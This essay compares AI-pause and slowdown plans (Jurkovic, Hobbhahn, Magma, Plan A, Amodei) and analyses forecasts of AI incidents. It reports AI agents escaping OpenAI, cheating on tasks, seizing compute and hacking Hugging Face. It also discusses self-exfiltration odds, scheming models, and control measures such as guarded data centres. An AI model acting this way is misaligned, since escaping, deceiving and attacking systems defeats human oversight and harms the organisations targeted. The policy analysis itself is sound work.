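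This is a good reply given his aim. An AI company that moves away to avoid a slowdown is slowed by the move itself, at a time when Jurkovic thinks months matter a great deal, whereas a state gains nothing when a company moves away to avoid a tax. Companies also have fewer places to go than they used to. Singer and colleagues say New York and Illinois have frameworks similar to SB 53, though these wouldn't stop a company that had left California to avoid a pause.

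But the delay happens only once. After a few months the company would be working again, somewhere California couldn't regulate its research. A stricter pause also makes leaving more attractive, since a company facing a year-long halt might well prefer a few months of disruption. Moving staff also disrupts research less as AI, which doesn't have to relocate, does more of the work. Anthropic said in September that AI leads more than a quarter of its research and development.

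Companies may not need to relocate to avoid a safety law. Moses says a Justice Department task force on AI litigation is targeting California's laws, among others, and he expects any binding safety requirement to face federal pushback. If a judge suspended the law during the case, companies could avoid complying for most of Jurkovic's window. That seems a bigger threat to his plan than relocation, at least for a law the companies dislike, though Moses thinks a well-written law on safety requirements could win their support.

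### Checking a pause

Jurkovic would rely mostly on outside evaluators to check that companies in the US are keeping to a pause, and on checks of the chips themselves for the rest of the world. This makes sense because the US government can require American companies to let evaluators in, but not companies in China.

The supply of evaluators could be a problem even at home. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the skills to staff a strong auditing regime, such as one proposed in Massachusetts, and that training them may take longer than many expect. METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. At that rate, ten people could watch four companies all the time. Catching a company that is trying to hide something would take more people, and probably more access, than METR needed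 to make an estimate at a company that had invited it in.

California's timetable is also tight. The criteria for its approved auditors are due in May 2027, just as Jurkovic's window begins, and the auditors then have to apply. If the state wanted to check a pause before the autumn, it might have to rely on groups like METR that already do this kind of work.

Jurkovic has also suggested a cruder method: stopping new data centres from going online. He said this wasn't quite his area, and that the important question was how much of the computing power used in today's frontier training runs had come online in the past year. He had asked Claude for an estimate and got 50 to 70%. If that's right, companies now have between two and just over three times the computing power for training that their older data centres alone could supply, and a freeze would prevent the next similar increase. A freeze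 is easy to check because data centres are hard to hide. But it would leave all existing computers running, so it would do little to prevent an intelligence explosion driven by better research on the same chips.

A pause by the United States alone could also last only about as long as its lead over China. Lifland thinks this lead is far shorter than the many years of slowdown that would make the risk very small, and so thinks an international agreement will probably be necessary.

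### Waiting for a worse incident

Jurkovic recommends lobbying Congress or the Trump administration only if a major incident, roughly ten times as severe as the one at Hugging Face, happens within six months of his post (by about mid-May 2027).

Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) summarise the Hugging Face incident in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since their campaign's book of the same name came out. AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and soon reached the internet. Large numbers of them worked together to cheat on tasks and to get computing resources and internet access. They became much more active online in June, and in July they started hacking other companies, including Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed part of this at the end of July. In August, a METR investigation showed that the incident had been much worse than the first announcements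 implied. The three writers are campaigning against developing superintelligence, so they have a reason to tell the story vividly, but OpenAI and Hugging Face also published reports on the incident.

Jurkovic has published forecasts of several kinds of incident up to 1 July 2027. He offered them as quick guesses and warned that they are correlated.

| Event by 1 July 2027 | Probability |
| --- | --- |
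| Another incident in which a real company loses days of work defending itself against AI agents | 50% |
| A cyberattack costlier than NotPetya, the 2017 attack that did $10 billion of damage | 60% |
| A cyberattack ten times as costly as NotPetya | 10% |
| Public reports that a near-frontier AI copied itself out of its company without instructions to do so | 25% |
| A blackout of more than a day for over 10 million people in a country not at war | 5% |

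None of these forecasts is for Jurkovic's condition. The 50% is for an incident like the one at Hugging Face, but his condition requires one ten times worse. The 10% is for an attack ten times worse than NotPetya, which is far more than the condition requires. An attack that cost more than NotPetya would do vastly more damage than one that took up a few days of a company's time. So if only financial damage counted, his forecasts would make the condition more likely than not.

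But people can also carry out a $10 billion cyberattack, with or without much help from AI, so Congress might respond by spending more on cyber defence and leaving AI development alone. An incident in which AI agents acted against their developers' wishes would be a much better argument for a pause, but his forecasts suggest that a severe one is less likely. He gives a 50% chance that, if an AI does copy itself out, its company can't convince the AI safety community that it has found and deleted every copy. Multiplying this by the 25% in the table gives a 12.5% chance of an AI loose on the internet with no clear way to remove it, which would surely count as a severe incident.

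His two NotPetya forecasts allow another rough estimate. They imply that a record-breaking attack has a one-in-six chance of being ten times as costly as NotPetya. If the severity of incidents like the one at Hugging Face followed the same pattern, the 50% would become about 8%. That is only a guess, because there's no particular reason it should, but it's not far from the other figure. Both figures cover a period that ends six weeks after Jurkovic's deadline. The chance of the condition being met could therefore be around one in ten or well over one in two, depending on which incidents count. Jurkovic would need to define "severe" more precisely before anyone could tell whether it had been met.

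Meeting the condition would only make lobbying worth trying. The original incident helped persuade company leaders to ask for federal law, but Trump still refused. Public opinion might make a second refusal harder, since a poll cited by Hashim and colleagues found that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". If the new incident came in May, Congress would have about six months to pass a law before Jurkovic's window closed. Having a bill already written, as he advised in 2024, would help a great deal.

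## How does his plan differ from other people's?

Jurkovic works backwards from a deadline, asking what could still make a difference before the people doing AI research lose control of it. Other plans for short timelines assign the work to different people and give them more or less time. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, published one on LessWrong in January 2025, less than two weeks after Jurkovic's first post. Another LessWrong plan from early 2025 advises an imaginary AI company called Magma. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project released Plan A, which describes what America should do between now and 2040. Amodei has set out his position in two essays, from September and the end of November 2026.

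| Plan | Who acts | Does development slow? | Alignment work it relies on | Time gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jurkovic (2026) | AI companies or California; Washington after a severe incident | Yes, sharply, within 6 to 12 months | Some work on the first automated researchers | No figure given |
| Hobbhahn | AI companies and the researchers they listen to | Not assumed | An AI that speeds up alignment research and isn't scheming | None |
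| Magma | One company near the frontier | Not at first | Trustworthy AI researchers that take over the work | Depends on whether others agree to pause |
| Plan A | The US and China | Yes, under a joint ceiling | Years of work by closely guarded AIs as able as top human geniuses | About 12 years, counting from early 2028 |
| Amodei | AI companies, then governments | Yes, without stopping | Developers' work on current models | He hopes for a year or two |

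### Leaving it to the companies

Hobbhahn assumed that governments would not react in time. He pictured AGI coming from one or a few American projects, which the government would help protect from spies while leaving technical decisions to the companies. He therefore set two minimum goals for those companies. They must keep model weights and research secrets safe from even the most capable thieves, and they must ensure that the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research is not successfully scheming.

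He sorted the measures into two layers, the first essential and the second valuable but less urgent. The first includes keeping the chain of thought readable and using monitoring and control measures that would still protect a company if its alignment training had failed. If all this works, the company gets an AI it can trust to do the rest of the alignment research. Jurkovic wanted something close to this in 2024, when he too was mainly worried about handing that research over to AI.

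The plan is weakest on what happens after a safeguard detects a problem. One commenter noted that a company or a government might see clearly that its model was scheming and continue anyway because of the race. The technical measures don't give anyone a reason to stop. The commenter also noted that the plan ends with the first aligned AGI and doesn't cover what happens when someone else steals or copies it.

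Another commenter asked for a counterpart that put governments first, in which people would try to get the US government to oversee AGI development, curb the race and improve security. The commenter thought Hobbhahn's assumption was reasonable but far from certain, since the US government had become more involved after ChatGPT than many people expected, and governments can act suddenly after a shock, as Congress did when it passed the Patriot Act after 9/11. Hobbhahn replied that he would love to see someone write such a plan. Jurkovic's second post partly does so, though he shares much of Hobbhahn's pessimism about the US government.

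The Magma plan is also for a company, but it covers more possible endings. Magma's only aim is to reduce the risk that AI systems, or a small group of people using them, take over, even if this means doing dangerous things itself. The plan assumes that:

- Magma is within a few months of the frontier
- AI will be able to automate AI research within three years at the latest
- vastly superhuman AI might follow within a year of that
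- nobody knows how hard it will be to make such AI safe

The last assumption explains why the plan doesn't favor pushing for an immediate, total shutdown. As an invented example, suppose an all-out campaign for a shutdown has a 5% chance of success and would require Magma to give up its position at the frontier. If safety is so hard that careful work at Magma has only a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe, the campaign is the better choice, but if that work has a 50% chance, the campaign would be a terrible mistake. A company that doesn't know which case it is in has good reason to keep its position and see what it learns.

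Under the plan, Magma would at first scale at close to full speed and spend most of its safety effort on preparation. The rationale is that early models pose little extreme risk and rivals wouldn't follow a slowdown anyway. Later, Magma might hand over to AI researchers it trusts, join a long coordinated pause (the preferred outcome), or slow down alone, which would let others overtake it but make its warnings more believable.

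But the Magma plan's advice to scale at full speed applies only until AI has made the software side of AI research about three times as fast, which by the plan's guess would speed up overall progress about 1.5 times. The AI Futures Project's estimate for Anthropic is already higher, at 1.7 times, though the two numbers use different baselines and the 1.7 may be too high. Even past the threshold, the plan says only that slowing down at some point is probably wise. Still, someone who accepted the plan in early 2025 could by now be close to agreeing with Jurkovic.

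### A treaty with China

Plan A is written as a story in which America makes only good choices and every other country behaves as it naturally would. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The US and China first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is possible because only a few companies design or make them. They then find existing chips using customer records and the large size of data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5% of them. Finally, they move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors can watch what the other is doing, so neither side has to trust the other.

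From the early 2030s, both countries raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they hold it at about the level of top human geniuses and set enormous numbers of AIs at that level to work on alignment. These AIs may not be fully aligned, so they work in guarded data centres they can't escape. Around 2040, once people are very sure that AI is aligned, they give it the final say over things like nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows soon after. At that stage, Alexander would be willing to wait until 2100 if the AIs advised it.

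Plan A has a deadline too, because a treaty can't hold forever. Arms control agreements tend to collapse after a few years or decades. The 1.5% of chips that a cheating country might hide could also produce an intelligence explosion, which the AI Futures Project thinks would take somewhat more than a decade. And chips and algorithms keep improving. Once a university could afford to train a dangerous AI, inspectors would have too many places to check.

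Jurkovic's deadline, November 2027, is much closer. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology for monitoring the data centres is one to two years away, so even a president who wanted the treaty today might not be able to verify it until after that deadline. If Jurkovic is right about the dates, something like his plan has to come before Plan A.

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, recommends roughly this order. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that America is serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

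A pause could also make the treaty harder to get. In Plan A, China agrees partly because it is behind and an enforced tie would be an improvement. Every month that America pauses alone narrows the gap, so China has less to gain from a tie. Lifland's proposal could still work, since China also has its own reasons to fear uncontrolled AI, but negotiations should start before the pause or very soon after it begins. Patel reports that Kokotajlo and Erdil, who disagree about timelines, both think America should stop antagonising China if it will need a treaty.

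The sharper disagreement is over when the leading companies should use their lead. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes a Plan C for a world without a global pause. The leading companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their joint lead lasted. They would pause at the last possible moment, because AI on the brink of superintelligence would be the most useful for alignment research. A company with a six-month lead that pauses for six months in 2027, as Jurkovic might want, would have no lead left for this later pause. But if it waits and the intelligence explosion is faster than expected, it may never get to pause.

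Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum, thinks Plan C amounts to racing. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that it would have much the same result as an openly nationalistic plan for America to dominate AI, since in both the supposed good guys go as fast as they can. This is a little unfair, because Alexander's companies are supposed to stop before the end. But they have to build the dangerous model first, and everyone else has to trust them to stop when they have the most to lose by stopping. Irving's limited pause, which a company can end if nobody joins, would partly solve this problem because it would use up only part of the lead.

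### Pacing without pausing

Amodei worries about much the same period as Jurkovic. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as the ones in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet. He also thought extra time had become far more useful since 2023, when people first proposed a pause. Models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous AI might behave, and he compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study the real problem. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

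Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. He uses "pacing" to mean that training continues while companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders confirm that they do.

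Amodei's theory of change is a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company attracts the best staff and competitors copy its practices to keep up. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad trade-off if the "top" is still far from safe enough, especially since Amodei accepts that a company can raise others' standards from second place.

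Amodei's dual role also makes some people uneasy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed the rules. Jurkovic's hope for a slowdown without government is open to the same objection, because each company would still choose its own commitments, even if his outside evaluators could tell the public whether it was keeping them.

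In Part 2, Amodei calls for federal law on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei says, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that this law should mostly be a floor and states should be free to go further in most areas. This matters to Jurkovic because a federal law that overrode state rules could stop California from setting its own.

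### How much time would a waiting period gain?

The speed limit is the most concrete part of Amodei's proposal. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own as an experiment. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, it is also delaying its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data.

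Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of what each measure would achieve. He says the first two are highly uncertain.

| Measure | What it delays | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
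| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

The six-week delay achieves much less than the 14-day wait because it happens only once and leaves the rest of the company's research running. Staff and AI agents can keep testing ideas and improving training methods during the delay, so the run starts with better methods and the company recovers most of the lost time. Lifland suspects that the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect, but the true effect would have to be at least five times the estimate to match that of the 14-day wait.

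A waiting period slows the feedback loop itself, and does so with every new model. Each wait delays the company's research by less than its full length, because the company keeps working with its previous model. As a simplified example, suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last one did. During a 75-day wait, the company does research that the new model would have finished in 50 days, so it loses 25 days. Over three models, it would lose 75 days. With a 14-day wait, it would lose just under five days per model, or 14 days over three models.

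These numbers are invented, but they are close to the AI Futures Project's estimates for full research automation. They may also explain why the delay grows later on. More models have had to wait by then, and if each one is a bigger jump than the last, the company loses more of each wait. If a model made research ten times as fast, the company would lose 90% of the waiting time.

Lifland's estimates also rest on assumptions that favor the policy. He assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Amodei's version applies only to significantly better models, so a company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in small enough steps. Lifland's estimate for the 14-day wait depends on Anthropic keeping that wait in place throughout the acceleration, which it has not promised to do.

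Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day offer to a driver somewhere near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows down from 90 km/h to 85. He thinks the driver has to stop. He optimistically supposes that six more generations of models are to come, and even if each wait lasted the full 14 days, the total would be only 12 weeks.

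Jurkovic has not said how many months "aggressive pacing" should gain, but none of these measures seems to qualify. A delay of two months, or even five, would leave his median date for superintelligence in 2028 and fall well short of the year or two that Amodei himself wants. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, delaying full research automation by a year would take waits of 12 to 18 months, and by then a company would hardly be using new models for AI research at all. Larsen and Dean think their cap on compute for capabilities would gain about a year. It does more because it limits the research as well as the tools.

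The length of a pause or wait doesn't show how much it slows research. A company could pause training for six weeks and barely slow its research. Anyone following Jurkovic's advice to lobby AI companies should ask what share of the research will stop, for how long, and whether newer models can keep speeding up the rest. Lifland still welcomes the 14-day wait, partly because it lets a company practise.

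### The case against any pause

The LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that even a successful pause would be a mistake. In wolajacy's view, AI progress is driven only by steadily improving chips and rapidly growing investment. Investment depends on momentum and market sentiment, so if a pause broke the momentum, investors would leave, and people who expected to resume in a year or two would find that nobody would pay for it. A pause would therefore probably lead to an "AI winter", a long period of low funding and slow progress. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than running a moderate risk of extinction.

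Nobody knows how to stop a boom this large and restart it on schedule, but a pause on frontier development needn't stop companies from selling the models they already have, and those sales would give investors a reason to stay. The data centres would still be there. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading when Amodei announced the waiting period and the training delay, Parekh reports. The rise shows little about how investors would react to a real halt, since these measures barely slow the company down, but talk of slowing down didn't frighten them away.

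AI safety researcher Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that humanity would stop AI and then fail to restart it for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compares people with this worry to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She thinks it is far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping too much.

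Her case is strongest if the danger is large and close. Suppose a permanent halt would be exactly as bad as extinction, which is generous to wolajacy. A pause that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points would then be worth it unless it carried more than a 10% chance of a permanent halt. An AI winter of ten or twenty years is much more likely than a permanent one, and much less bad. But if a pause lowers the risk by only one point, because nobody uses the time well or China catches up, wolajacy's objection is much harder to dismiss.

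A long delay has other drawbacks, and some supporters of slowing down take them seriously. Amodei says his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that preventing technological progress has historically been one of the worst bets, and that the longer the world waits for AI, the longer it remains exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help with. He thinks waiting for decades could be justified, but not for centuries. Jurkovic initially asks for a much shorter delay, so these drawbacks would matter more for the long international slowdown that Lifland wants to follow it.
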